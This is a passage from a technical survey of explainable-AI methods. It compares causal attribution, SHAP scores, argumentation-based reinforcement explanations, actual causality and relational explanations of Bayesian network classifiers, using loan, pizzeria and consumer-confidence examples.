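$$\tau_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_i = +1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_i = -1)]}{\sigma_Y},$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, $\sigma_Y$ is its standard deviation, and +1 and −1 are one standard deviation above and below the feature's mean. There is no requirement that the effects of different features add up to anything. FADO (Feature-wise Amortized Do-Operators) is a neural network that takes a whole table of data and estimates this effect for every column at once. For training, Flaxman and colleagues generated tables from random structural causal models of eleven types. They knew the equations behind each table, so they could compute the true effects and train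 the network to predict them. A user then needs only the data and no causal graph.

One of their tests has the same structure as our chain, in which the first feature affects the outcome only through the second. Across 50 versions of it, the true effects averaged 1.08 for the first feature and 1.58 for the second. The SHAP scores were 0.08 and 0.60, close to the marginal pattern in which the first feature gets nothing. FADO's estimates were 0.56 and 1.10, so it detected the first feature's effect but underestimated it by about half.

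A larger comparison used eight settings with 500 simulated causal models each. The correlation between estimated and true effects ranged from 0.79 to 0.98 for FADO and from 0.34 to 0.64 for SHAP. SHAP was not designed to estimate these effects, so the gap reflects the methods' different purposes more than their quality. The test models also came from the same families as the training models, which favours FADO. Even so, LiNGAM, a causal discovery method for linear relationships with non-normal noise, did better than FADO where its assumptions held. With 13 features, its correlation was 0.97, against 0.89 for FADO.

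FADO's lowest figure, 0.79, came from linear models with normally distributed noise. In such models, as in the reversed chain, arrows in either direction can fit the data equally well. Flaxman and colleagues show that the ideal version of their estimator then returns an average over the causal models that fit, weighted by how common each was in the training mixture. The estimate therefore depends partly on what they chose to simulate.

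They also tested causal Shapley values, using the true causal model. In the linear setting, these reached a correlation of only 0.59 with the true effects, slightly below the 0.62 of plain correlation with the outcome. One reason may be that, as in our chain, they share credit among causes on the same path, which makes each score differ from the effect. Another Shapley method, do-Shapley, applies to the outcome in the world instead of a model's prediction. It reached 0.95 with the true causal model, while FADO reached 0.99 without it. Knowing the graph helped most when hidden variables influenced several features. In the linear case, do-Shapley then reached 0.94 and FADO 0.80.

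The results on real data are more mixed. In a marketing experiment, a retailer randomly chose which customers received an e-mail and recorded who then visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues took the data on 42,613 customers and added a "leak" column that copied the outcome with some noise. Editing that column could not make anybody visit the website, so its true effect is zero. SHAP ranked the column first. FADO estimated its effect at 1.03 and the e-mail's at −0.01. On 124 other randomised trials, FADO's estimates of the treatment effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the trial results, compared with 0.96 for CausalPFN, a network built to estimate the effect of one named treatment. Flaxman and colleagues conclude that FADO ranks features reliably but doesn't estimate effect sizes accurately. However, FADO ranked the leak column above the e-mail, which suggests that its rankings need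 checking too.

However accurate it is, FADO cannot explain why the bank refused a particular loan, because it doesn't use the bank's model and its effects are averages over a population. It explains only the world, not the model. Given a table of past loans and repayments, it would return the same numbers whichever program the bank used for its decisions.

Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) also start from a causal model. In *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, they build a formal framework on the philosopher David Lewis's view that an explanation summarises an event's causal history. According to Flaxman and colleagues, a 2026 version of their report proves that, without causal assumptions, no method, including SHAP and LIME, can satisfy all of the report's requirements for an explanation.

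### What a causally corrected score leaves out

SHAP assigns credit better with a correct causal graph, but it still gives each feature a single score, which doesn't show how the feature affected the prediction. This hardly matters on the two-variable chain, where an indirect effect of income can only go through savings, but with ten features it could go through any of the others.

Beckers shows why an applicant might need to know the causal route to a decision. Suppose a bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000, and savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000, so the bank will grant the loan. If told only that this income and deposit are enough, the applicant may see no need for such high savings and spend 20,000 of them. The total then drops to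 150,000, and the bank refuses the loan. The advice was correct only if the savings were left untouched. Scores for all three features would have listed savings as a separate contribution, but would not have shown that income and the deposit affect the decision through savings.

Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in a score. Suppose the bank's model outputs savings minus debt, and each unit of income raises both by one unit on average, since people with higher incomes can also borrow more. The causal Shapley value of income is then 0, as are its direct and indirect parts. This is correct as a net effect, but income would get the same value if it had no connection with savings or debt. Shapley Flow does better here, assigning +1 to the path through savings and −1 to the path through debt for an applicant with an income of 1.

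Scoring the arrows of a causal graph is not enough when one factor changes the effect of another. The two banks in the previous section gave a refused applicant the same marginal scores, although a high income cancels missed payments only at the first bank. Income and payment history were independent in that example, so the causal graph has no arrow between them and the marginal scores need no correction. The conditional and causal scores are therefore also the same at both banks. Shapley Flow would draw one arrow from each feature to the decision and label the arrows with the same two scores. The graph would distinguish the banks only if it included the extra arrow from the first bank's argument graph, which runs from "high income" to the step from missed payments to refusal.

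## Turning a causal model into supports and attacks: the restaurant example

Somebody who knew each bank's rule decided where to draw the arrows in the two banks' argument graphs. Rago and colleagues replace this judgement with a test. They start from a causal model and one input, and consider every arrow from a variable to another that directly depends on it. For each arrow, they use an intervention to work out what value the second variable would take if the first had a different value. If the result fits a fixed pattern, the arrow becomes a support or an attack. The workshop paper *Forging Argumentative Explanations from Causal Models* (Rago, Russo and colleagues, 2021) presented the idea, and a conference paper with proofs followed in 2022.

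### A group outside a pizzeria

Both papers use the example of a group of people deciding whether to enter a pizzeria. The causal model has four variables, each either 1 (true) or 0 (false):

- $U_1$: the menu has the correct spelling of "margherita", the pizza, instead of that of the cocktail;
- $U_2$: the pizzas come with pineapple;
- $V_1$: the place seems genuinely Italian;
- $V_2$: the group enters.

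The first two are exogenous, and the equations for the others are

$$V_1 = U_1 \wedge \neg U_2, \qquad V_2 = V_1.$$

So the pizzeria seems Italian if the spelling is right and there is no pineapple, and the group enters if it seems Italian. The causal graph, which Rago and colleagues call the influence graph, has arrows from $U_1$ and $U_2$ to $V_1$, and from $V_1$ to $V_2$. The arrows don't show that correct spelling counts towards the pizzeria seeming Italian and pineapple counts against it.

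### The test for a support or an attack

Let $f_W[u]$ be the value of variable $W$ when the exogenous variables have the values $u$, and let set($W = w$) mean that we give $W$ the value $w$, by an intervention if $W$ is endogenous. The arrow from $W_1$ to $W_2$ is a support at the input $u$ if it meets three conditions:

1. $f_{W_2}[u, \text{set}(W_1 = w)] \ge f_{W_2}[u]$ for every $w$ above the present value of $W_1$;
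2. $f_{W_2}[u, \text{set}(W_1 = w)] \le f_{W_2}[u]$ for every $w$ below the present value of $W_1$;
3. at least one of these changes gives a strict inequality.

For an attack, the inequalities in the first two conditions are reversed. Arrows that qualify as neither supports nor attacks are removed, and the rest form a reinforcement explanation for that input.

The first two conditions allow for changes that make no difference. Suppose a bank's credit score rises with savings up to 10,000 and then stays level. For an applicant with 15,000, more savings wouldn't change the score, but savings below 10,000 would lower it, so savings still support the score. The third condition excludes variables that have no effect, which would otherwise count as both supporters and attackers. The test requires ordered values, so it doesn't directly apply to a variable such as marital status.

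Rago and colleagues call a set of such tests, one for each kind of arrow, an explanation mould. The workshop paper begins with a different mould, which has only supports. In it, one variable supports another if both are true or both are false, and changing the first would change the second. When the spelling is correct and there is no pineapple, this mould gives a chain from the spelling to "Italian" to "enter" and leaves out pineapple. The choice of mould depends on the kinds of reason that the intended users want and understand. Users can also leave out variables that don't interest them.

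### Inverting a property

The conditions come from the theory of gradual semantics, the rules that give each argument in a graph a strength. Researchers usually start with a graph of attacks and supports, apply a semantics to it, and check whether the resulting strengths behave sensibly. One criterion is bi-variate reinforcement, which Leila Amgoud and Jonathan Ben-Naim formulated in 2018. It requires that strengthening an attacker never strengthens its target and that strengthening a supporter never weakens its target. A rule that sets an argument's strength to 1 divided by (1 + the summed strengths of its attackers) behaves this way. Under this rule, an argument whose only attacker has strength 0.5 gets 0.67, which falls to 0.5 if the attacker's strength rises to 1.

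Rago and colleagues invert this procedure, using the property to construct a graph from a given semantics instead of to judge a semantics on a given graph. They treat the value that the causal model gives each variable as its strength, so they start with strengths but no attacks or supports. They then label an arrow as an attack or a support if the values along it behave as the property requires of that relation.

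Every reinforcement explanation therefore satisfies the property, and its labels are true of the causal model. This is an advantage over labels chosen by intuition, but it isn't evidence that the causal model describes pizzerias or borrowers accurately.

### Three menus

To compare the graphs with Shapley values, we assume that the four combinations of spelling and pineapple are equally common. The average of $V_1$ is then ¼. It rises to ½ if we know only that the spelling is right or only that there is no pineapple, and falls to 0 if we know only that the spelling is wrong or only that there is pineapple.

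| Menu ($U_1$, $U_2$) | $V_1$ | Arrows into $V_1$ | Score of spelling | Score of pineapple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct spelling, no pineapple (1, 0) | 1 | spelling supports, pineapple attacks | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Correct spelling, pineapple (1, 1) | 0 | pineapple attacks | 1/8 | −3/8 |
| Wrong spelling, pineapple (0, 1) | 0 | none | −1/8 | −1/8 |

In all three cases $V_1$ also supports $V_2$, because changing whether the pizzeria seems Italian would change whether the group enters.

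On the first menu, either a spelling mistake or pineapple would make the pizzeria stop seeming Italian, so both features have an arrow. Their scores are equal, since each feature raises the average from ¼ to ½ if it comes first and from ½ to 1 if it comes second. Pineapple has a positive score but its arrow is an attack. These are consistent because the score measures how much the feature's actual value, the absence of pineapple, contributes to lifting the result above the average, while the label describes the effect of an increase in pineapple. According to the workshop paper, the absence of pineapple could also be regarded as a support, and a slightly more complex mould would include it.

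Scores for the group's decision would be the same two numbers, because $V_2$ always equals $V_1$, and they would omit the intermediate step of the pizzeria seeming Italian. The graph includes this step, so one can read from it that the group enters because the pizzeria seems Italian, and that it seems Italian because the menu has the right spelling and no pineapple.

Another advantage of the graph is that it correctly identifies pineapple as the one thing to change on the second menu. Removing the pineapple would make the pizzeria seem Italian, while a spelling mistake would make no difference, so only pineapple has an arrow. The spelling still scores 1/8, because learning about it first raises the average from ¼ to ½. The good spelling did not partly make up for the pineapple, since $V_1$ is 0 with either spelling, but an owner who wants more customers could take the two scores to mean that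 it did.

The third menu has both a spelling mistake and pineapple, and fixing only one doesn't change the result because the other remains. Neither arrow passes the test, so the explanation gives no reason why the pizzeria doesn't seem Italian. The scores are more informative here because they show that both features lowered the result below the average, by equal amounts.

Even so, the scores don't show that both features would have to change together. Consider a second model, $V_1 = ¼ + ¼U_1 - ¼U_2$, which rates how Italian the pizzeria seems on a scale. Its average is also ¼, its output on the third menu is also 0, and both scores are again −1/8. But in this model, changing either feature alone raises the output to ¼, so the reinforcement explanation has a support from the spelling and an attack from the pineapple. The missing arrows in the original model are therefore informative to a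 reader who knows that arrows stand for single changes, but other readers may well conclude that neither feature had anything to do with the result.

### The two banks again

The first bank refuses only applicants with both a low income and missed payments, while the second subtracts points for each problem. For an applicant with both, the two banks have the same reinforcement explanation, as they had the same attribution scores. At either bank, removing one of the problems would improve the result, so both problems attack the result. The hand-drawn graphs differed by an arrow from "high income" to the step from missed payments to refusal. The method never draws such an arrow, because it only labels arrows between two variables.

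The banks' graphs do differ for an applicant with a high income and missed payments. The first bank would approve this applicant with or without the missed payments, so missed payments have no arrow in its graph. In the second bank's graph, they attack the credit score. The attribution scores for missed payments also differ, at −0.2 for the first bank and −0.6 for the second, but the −0.2 is misleading because clearing the payment record would not help this applicant at the first bank. Someone would have to compare the graphs of several applicants to learn the first bank's rule from reinforcement explanations.

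### What the proofs guarantee

Rago and colleagues prove that these graphs have several desirable properties. Most of the proofs are short because the properties follow closely from the definition. Some of these results are more useful to a reader than others.

Uniqueness means that the same causal model, input and choice of variables always give the same graph. Exact Shapley values are also reproducible, but LIME's random sampling can make two runs differ. The graphs also have no cycles, so nothing is a reason for itself, and no arrow is both a support and an attack.

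Relevance means that every arrow in the explanation joins a variable to one of its direct causes in the causal model. In the restaurant example, the lack of pineapple can only lead to "enter" through "Italian". Rago and colleagues think that the lack of pineapple may not be enough reason to enter a restaurant, and that the intermediate step supplies the missing justification. But if the causal model is wrong about which variables depend on which, the explanation's arrows will be wrong too.

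Counterfactuality is the most useful guarantee for somebody who wants a different outcome. In a model whose variables are all binary, changing the variable at the start of any arrow in the explanation changes the variable at its end. If the variables have more than two values, the guarantee is only that some change to the first variable will affect the second, and the graph doesn't show which change.

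The guarantee covers one arrow at a time, although readers will naturally follow a chain of arrows. Following a chain works in the restaurant example, where correcting whatever stops the pizzeria from seeming Italian also brings the group in. It can fail where a variable acts through two routes. In the model that outputs savings minus debt, each unit of income adds one unit to both. Income therefore supports savings and debt, savings support the output, and debt attacks it. This is more informative than income's causal Shapley value of 0, but the arrows don't show how large each effect is, so readers can't tell from the graph that the two routes cancel out and raising income leaves the output unchanged.

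In binary models, a supporter always has the same value as its target, and an attacker always has the opposite value. The set of true variables is therefore coherent. This means that no true variable attacks another, either directly or through a chain of supports with an attack at its beginning or end. It also means that no two true variables imply opposite values for a third.

Coherence makes the graph easier to read, but it leaves out the outweighed reasons that people expect in a list of reasons for and against. When a binary conclusion is true, every true variable with an arrow to it is a supporter, so a true reason against the conclusion cannot appear. This is why the correct spelling is missing from the second menu's graph. Most people would say that the spelling counted in the pizzeria's favour but the pineapple overrode it, and the score of 1/8 is closer to that description than the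 missing arrow is.

### Features that push in both directions

In *On the Tradeoff Between Correctness and Completeness in Argumentative Explainable AI*, Potyka, Yin and Toni call an explanation correct if every effect it shows exists, and complete if it shows every effect that exists. They point out that a graph can have only correct arrows and still omit most of what a model does. For example, a graph with no arrows contains no errors. One of the critics, Toni, is also one of the inventors of reinforcement explanations.

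One of their examples is a detector of unusual readings. Its only feature $x$ is how far a reading lies above or below the typical value, and its output is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x^2}},$$

which is 0.5 for a typical reading, about 0.73 at $x = 1$ or $x = -1$, and about 0.98 at $x = 2$ or $x = -2$. The detector flags a reading when the output is at least 0.7. For a reading of $x = 1$, a rise to 2 increases the output, so $x$ is not an attacker. A fall to −2 also increases it, so $x$ is not a supporter either. If $x$ can be any number, the same problem occurs at every reading. The explanation is then empty, although the output depends on $x$ and nothing else.

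The result is a little better if we explain the yes-or-no flag instead of the probability. A reading of 2 is already flagged, so no change can raise the output, and moving $x$ closer to 0 removes the flag. The feature therefore counts as a supporter. For a typical reading, the feature is still left out of the explanation, because a large change in either direction would trigger the flag.

Such U-shaped effects are common. Potyka and colleagues mention health risks, which can rise when blood pressure or weight is either too low or too high. An explanation of a patient's low risk could thus leave out their healthy blood pressure. A SHAP score would usually show that blood pressure lowered the risk, but not that a change in either direction would be dangerous.

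One solution is to divide the feature into ranges and give each its own argument, such as "blood pressure above the healthy range". These ranges can be hard to find. In an ensemble of decision trees, the splits show where the output can change, but such points are hard to find in a large neural network. Very narrow ranges make the explanation needlessly long, while wide ones can hide an effect or give it the wrong label.

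Potyka and colleagues also describe a problem with features whose effects depend on each other. They consider a graph that covers all inputs at once, where a feature gets an arrow only if it pushes the output in the same direction whatever values the other features take. For a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is 1, this graph has no arrows. By the same rule, the spelling and the pineapple would have no arrows to "Italian", because each has no effect for one value of the other.

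Reinforcement explanations avoid much of this problem because they cover only one input. If the first of the two features is 1 and the second is 0, lowering the first or raising the second changes the output from 1 to 0, so the first is a supporter and the second an attacker. The reader must remember that these labels may be reversed for another input. Potyka and colleagues conjecture that a general graph with one argument per feature can be both correct and complete only if each feature always pushes the output in the same direction, whatever the values of the other features. More expressive graphs can include arguments for combinations of features, or joint attacks and supports. One can turn many neural networks into argument graphs that match them exactly, but such a graph may be no easier to understand than the network.

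### What remains for an ordinary classifier

The restaurant explanation is attractive largely because of its middle step, "seems Italian", which somebody had to put into the causal model. A trained neural network doesn't come with such a variable. In the workshop paper, Rago and colleagues represent a neural network, or a simple Bayesian classifier, by a causal model in which every input feature has an arrow straight to every output class. The model has no arrows between features and no variables between inputs and outputs. They treat the classifier as a black box and leave both influences among the inputs and the network's intermediate variables to future work.

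For a loan application, the result lists which features support the decision, which attack it, and which have no label. It looks much like a SHAP chart without the sizes, and it doesn't explain how low income led to refusal. But the labels have a more definite meaning than the signs of SHAP scores, because each one describes how the output responds to changes in that feature. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommended running the model on altered inputs to find out what a change would do.

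The test takes little computation when features are binary. With thirty features, it requires thirty-one runs of the model, the original and one for each altered feature, while an exact Shapley calculation covers more than a billion subsets. A feature such as income has too many possible values to try them all, so in practice one would have to test a selection or use knowledge of the model's structure. Rago and colleagues leave the computational complexity open.

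Because the inputs are exogenous in this causal model, changing one leaves the others as they are. The explanation therefore describes how the classifier behaves, not how the applicant's circumstances affect each other. Rago and colleagues suggest using it to advise applicants, who could make a refusal less likely by increasing the features that attack it and decreasing those that support it. This works if the applicant can change one feature without changing the others. Somebody who spends their savings to pay off a debt changes two features, and the graph doesn't show which change has the larger effect.

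In *Explaining classifiers' outputs with causal models and argumentation*, Rago, Russo and colleagues (2023) compared reinforcement explanations with an established method on Bayesian and neural network classifiers. Rago identifies that method as SHAP in *A Little of That Human Touch*. The researchers reported that reinforcement explanations better highlighted specific relationships between features and classes, and did better on a common metric for counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to differ to get another result.

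This evidence deserves only moderate weight. Rago writes that the advantages hold "in certain conditions". D'Agostino, D'Asaro and Larese (2023) call the results promising but preliminary in *Advancing the Boundaries of Formal Argumentation*, their editorial for the journal issue with the article. The second advantage is unsurprising, because the method selects features by trying out changes to them, whereas SHAP divides credit for a prediction among them. Neither result shows that people understand the graphs. Rago accepts that an argument graph alone does not sufficiently explain a prediction to a person, and regards it as raw material for explanations in text, tables or conversation.

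### When no single change is enough

The third menu is a case of overdetermination, in which several factors are each enough for the outcome. Rago and colleagues state that reinforcement explanations are not meant for cases where an effect requires several changes at once. Ordinary lending rules can create such cases. Suppose a third bank refuses everybody who has a low income or missed payments. An applicant with only one of these problems gets a clear explanation, but one with both gets no reasons, because fixing either problem would still leave the other. In general, the more grounds a bank has that are each enough to refuse someone, the less a reinforcement explanation can contribute. If half of all applicants have a low income and one in five has missed payments, independently, SHAP gives each problem a score of −0.2 for an applicant with both.

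The trouble lies in the but-for test, which asks whether the outcome would have been different if one factor alone had been different. In binary models, an arrow in a reinforcement explanation is exactly a but-for test between two neighbouring variables. Philosophers and computer scientists have long known that this test misses some causes. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more refined definition of "actual causality", which exists in several versions. The one used here is the modified version that Halpern published in 2015. A set of variables with their actual values is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

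1. the variables really have these values, and the outcome really happened;
2. there is a way to change these variables that would have prevented the outcome, possibly while holding some other variables, the witnesses, at their actual values;
3. no smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

To apply this to the third menu, we treat the spelling and the pineapple as variables we can intervene on. If we correct only the spelling, the pizzeria still doesn't seem Italian, whether or not we hold the pineapple fixed. Removing only the pineapple doesn't change that either. If we change both, the pizzeria seems Italian, so the wrong spelling and the pineapple are a cause only in combination.

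At the third bank, where either problem is enough for a refusal, the applicant with both has one joint cause, "low income and missed payments". At the first bank, where a refusal requires both problems, the same applicant has two separate causes, because fixing either one would get the loan approved. A joint cause identifies what would have to change together, not what the bank needed in order to refuse. The logical notion of relevance from the debate about Shapley values could express what the bank needed, by showing that at the third bank low income guarantees a refusal on its own, and so do missed payments.

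But-for tests also fail in cases of preemption, where a backup would have produced the outcome if the actual cause had not. The witnesses in the second condition solve this problem. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has savings or a guarantor, and looks for a guarantor only if there are no savings. An applicant with savings gets the loan. If the applicant had no savings, the bank would have found a guarantor and approved the loan anyway, so the savings fail the but-for test. Reinforcement explanations fail in the same way. The other variables can change when we intervene on savings, so the approval gets no supporter. Under Halpern's definition, we can hold "no guarantor" at its actual value. The bank then refuses the loan if we remove the savings, so the savings count as a cause, as most people would say.

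### Actual causes in argument graphs

Liu, Shao and Liao (2026), in *Beyond But-for Test*, applied this definition to abstract argumentation. They turn an argument graph into a set of equations so that they can intervene on it, which is the opposite direction to Rago and colleagues. Under these equations, an argument is "in" (accepted) if all its attackers are "out" (rejected), out if at least one attacker is in, and undecided otherwise. An intervention replaces an argument's equation with a fixed label. They can then ask which arguments caused another to be accepted.

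Suppose the claim "the applicant is reliable" has one attacker, "the applicant missed payments". Two arguments defend the first claim by attacking the second: "the bank recorded the payments wrongly" and "the payments were not yet due". Nothing attacks these two defences, so they are accepted, the claim about missed payments is rejected, and the applicant counts as reliable. Rejecting only one defence doesn't change this result, because the other still defeats the claim about missed payments. The graph has the same structure as Liu and colleagues' example of overdetermination, and by their definition the two defences are jointly the cause.

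Liu and colleagues compared their method with four earlier ways of explaining why an argument is accepted. On the overdetermined graph, the first method, which looks for necessary arguments, returns only the accepted argument itself. The second looks for the most similar alternative labelling in which the argument is not accepted, and returns nothing because the graph has only one labelling. The third is based on sufficient arguments and returns each defence separately. The fourth looks for "root reasons", which are accepted arguments that have no attackers or defend themselves, and returns both defences. Liu and colleagues count this last result as a failure because root reasons cannot tell the two defences apart, but their own method returns the same pair. Their objection to root reasons is stronger on other graphs, where some root reasons do not affect whether the argument is accepted.

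They also prove a result that addresses the problem of empty explanations. If an accepted argument has attackers and attacks nothing itself, it always has at least one actual cause that includes another accepted argument. The but-for test does not guarantee this. Every single argument that passes the but-for test is also an actual cause, so the new definition keeps all the old answers.

Some of the answers also depend on how the definition of a cause handles cycles, because argument graphs can contain them and Halpern and Pearl's definition was made for causal models without them. In Dung's quarrel between two countries, i₁ and a attack each other, and i₂ attacks a. If we reject i₂, three labellings are possible: i₁ is accepted and a rejected, a is accepted and i₁ rejected, or both are undecided. Liu and colleagues' main definition requires only that i₁ is not accepted in some labelling after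 the change, so i₂ is a cause of i₁'s acceptance. Their stricter version requires that i₁ is not accepted in any of them, so i₂ is not a cause. They plan to look for conditions that suit cyclic graphs better.

The larger obstacle to explaining a classifier is the search for joint causes. Thirty binary features give thirty single changes to try, but 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Liu and colleagues leave algorithms and complexity analysis to future work. Their method also returns sets of arguments without showing the direction of each one's effect. An applicant at the third bank would learn that income and payment history had to change together, but would need the bank's rule, or another run of its program, to know how.

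## Explaining Bayesian network classifiers through relations between variables

Some classifiers have named steps between their inputs and their output, like "seems Italian" in the restaurant example. For these classifiers, researchers can draw a graph of reasons that follows the model's calculation.

### Classifiers with steps inside them

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables joined by arrows that form no cycles. Each variable has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its parents (the variables with arrows pointing to it). Once we observe some variables, the tables determine the probabilities of all the others. In a Bayesian network classifier, the observed variables are the features, some of the others are the classes to predict, and the output is the most probable value of each class. The simplest kind, naive Bayes, has one class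 with an arrow to every feature and no arrows between features.

In a chained classifier, the prediction of one classifier becomes an input to the next. *Influence-Driven Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Rago, Albini and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a small chain that predicts whether to play outside. The first classifier predicts rain from temperature and air pressure. The second uses that prediction, wind and temperature to predict whether to play. When wind and pressure are low and the temperature is medium, the chain predicts rain, and its final output is not to play. The model used the rain prediction to produce this output, but an ordinary SHAP or LIME explanation would list only wind, temperature and pressure.

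The arrows in a Bayesian network need not be causal, even though they look like those in a causal graph. *Explaining Bayesian Networks using Argumentation* (Timmer, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) describes a criminal case with five variables. A motive has arrows to a psychological report and to the crime, and the crime and the existence of an identical twin both have arrows to a DNA match. The suspect has a motive with probability 0.05, and the report is positive with probability 0.6 if there is a motive and 0.1 if there isn't. If we reverse the arrow between motive and report, the report is positive with probability 0.125, and the suspect has a motive with probability 0.24 after a positive report and about 0.02 after a negative one. Both versions give every combination of motive and report the same probability, although the report doesn't cause the motive. Reversing one of the arrows into the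 DNA match, however, would change which variables are independent. *A Two-phase Method for Extracting Explanatory Arguments from Bayesian Networks* (Timmer, Meyer and colleagues, 2016) explains that the directions mean nothing individually, but together they constrain the independences.

In a naive Bayes classifier for diagnosis, the arrows run from the disease to the symptoms, but the classifier predicts the disease from the symptoms. Rago and colleagues therefore draw their "influences" against the network's arrows. An influence from a symptom to a disease means that the classifier's prediction about the disease depends on the symptom. If the training data are biased or the network is badly built, the influences will reproduce the fault.

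### From support graphs to signed influences

To turn a network into arguments, Timmer and colleagues start from a variable of interest, here the crime, and add its parents, children and children's other parents as supporters. They then repeat this for each supporter. In the resulting support graph, the motive, the DNA match and the twin point to the crime, and the report points to the motive. Each node has a list of variables that may not appear further up its branch. These lists rule out circular arguments and a misleading argument from the twin to the DNA match to the crime. Although a twin makes a match more likely, and a match makes guilt more likely, a twin doesn't make guilt more likely. By the network's tables, the probability of guilt is 0.94 given a positive report and a match, and falls to 0.13 if the suspect is also known to have an identical twin.

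The second step builds arguments from the available evidence, and an argument that uses more evidence defeats one that uses less. Networks that differ only in the direction of reversible arrows have the same support graph, so the method's explanations contain no causal claims that depend on the direction of those arrows.

The support graph has no attack arrows, however, so the twin appears as a "supporter" of the crime. Another problem is that the rule for conclusions assigns each variable its most probable value given the evidence used. A positive report raises the probability of a motive only to 0.24, so the argument should conclude that there was no motive, yet the paper's drawing runs from the report to a motive and on to the crime. The 2016 version compares arguments by likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For the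 report and the motive this ratio is 0.6/0.1 = 6, a better measure of whether the report counts in favour of a motive. In *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (2024), Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues worked out when pieces of evidence belong in one argument and when in several. Participants in a medical evaluation rated the resulting explanations as more useful than those of an existing method.

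In *Relation-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2020), Albini, Rago and colleagues call one variable's influence on another critical if any change to the first, with the other influences held fixed, would change the predicted value of the second. An influence is potential if it is not critical but a change to the first variable could change the second's predicted value under some other combination of the remaining values.

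One of their classifiers admits or rejects university applicants by work experience, first-time application, entrance exam and grades. It rejects an applicant with none of the four, and no single change would alter that. Because the rejection is overdetermined, a reinforcement explanation would be empty, but this method's explanation lists all four as potential influences. If the applicant gains work experience, the classifier still rejects them, but grades become critical, meaning that changing them alone would reverse the decision. Work experience and good grades together would therefore be enough for admission. The method can also expose possible bias. For one prisoner whom a classifier predicted would not violate parole, "white" and "female" were both critical, so changing either one would have reversed the prediction.

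Critical influences were rare in two of the three test sets. In the US Congress set, 375 of 435 voting records had none, and neither did 547 of 675 prisoners in the other. Potential influences are more common, but finding them takes a lot of computation because the search has to go through combinations of values.

Rago and colleagues obtained more arrows with less computation by comparing probabilities instead of predicted values. A change that lowers the probability of refusal from 0.9 to 0.7 counts as an effect, even if the prediction is still "refuse". They defined a strict version, which compares a variable's current value with each alternative separately, and a looser one, which compares it with the average of the alternatives, weighted by how common they are. The group's most developed method is based on the strict version.

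### Three tests of descriptive accuracy

*Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* (Albini, Rago and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a medical system that predicts a high risk of disease and mentions a high value in the patient's blood test in its explanation. The patient may change their lifestyle to lower this value. If the system would have predicted the same risk with a low value, the explanation has misled the patient, even if the diagnosis is correct.

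Descriptive accuracy is the match between an explanation and the relationships inside the model, so it is a form of fidelity. Albini and colleagues define three versions of it for classifiers that output probabilities. Each version tests the arrows in an explanation of one input $x$. For an arrow from $V_i$ to $V_j$, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the current values of these two variables, either observed or predicted.

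An arrow has naive descriptive accuracy if at least one other value of $V_i$ would change the probability that $V_j = v_j$. This condition excludes only variables whose value makes no difference for the present input. SHAP gave low income a score of −0.05 for the first bank's approved applicant, and that score fails this test.

An arrow has structural descriptive accuracy if $V_j$ depends directly on $V_i$ in the classifier. In the chain about playing outside, LIME gave wind a negative contribution to rain, although the first classifier doesn't use wind. An arrow for this contribution would therefore lack structural descriptive accuracy.

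Dialectical descriptive accuracy is about the sign. A support from $V_i$ to $V_j$ has it if

$$P(V_j = v_j \mid x) > P(V_j = v_j \mid x, \text{set}(V_i = v')) \quad \text{for every } v' \neq v_i,$$

and for an attack the inequality is reversed. In other words, the present value of a supporter must make the present value of its target more probable than any alternative would, and the present value of an attacker must make it less probable than any alternative would. Every arrow that passes this test also passes the naive one.

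A dialectically accurate relational explanation (DARX) consists of all the classifier's direct dependencies that pass the dialectical test, labelled as supports or attacks. It therefore meets all three conditions by definition.

DARX graphs resemble reinforcement explanations, but their labels mean something different. For the menu with correct spelling and no pineapple, pineapple was an attacker in the reinforcement explanation. In a DARX, it would be a supporter, because its current value, "no pineapple", makes "seems Italian" more probable. This agrees with the sign of the SHAP score and is probably what most readers expect from a list of reasons.

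DARX can also handle some U-shaped effects, such as that of blood pressure. It shows healthy blood pressure as supporting a prediction of low risk, whereas a reinforcement explanation can leave it out. But DARX omits a feature whose effect always runs in the same direction if its value is in the middle of the range. Suppose the chance of approval rises with income, and the applicant is in the middle of three income bands. That band gives neither the highest nor the lowest chance of approval, so DARX draws no arrow for income. A reinforcement explanation would correctly show income as a support.

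### A drop in consumer confidence

The paper's main example is a toy classifier for a financial company. Its four features are the share price trend, a devaluation of the currency, a healthy housing market and a negative news cycle, and each is either + or −. A first classifier uses the last three to predict a drop in consumer confidence, and a second uses this prediction and the share price trend to predict a "problematic external event". In the case to be explained, all four features are +, and the classifiers predict both the drop in confidence and the event, each with probability 0.60.

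| Arrow | SHAP | SHAP along the structure | DARX |
|---|---|---|---|
| share price → event | −0.20 | −0.19 | attack |
| devaluation → event | +0.03 | – | – |
| housing → event | −0.05 | – | – |
| news → event | +0.25 | – | – |
| devaluation → drop in confidence | – | +0.04 | no arrow |
| housing → drop in confidence | – | −0.19 | attack |
| news → drop in confidence | – | +0.18 | support |
| drop in confidence → event | – | +0.31 | support |

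The ordinary SHAP graph has four arrows, all pointing directly at the event. It omits the drop in confidence, which is how the news affects the prediction. Devaluation scores +0.03, but the probability of the event would still be 0.60 without the devaluation, so the arrow from devaluation fails the naive test. (The text of *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* gives the probability without the devaluation as 1, but its table gives 0.60, which also fits the SHAP scores.)

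Albini and colleagues get the second graph by applying SHAP to each classifier in the chain separately. This restores the middle step, so every arrow is now structurally accurate. Devaluation still has a positive score, this time for the drop in confidence, although removing it would also leave the probability of the drop at 0.60.

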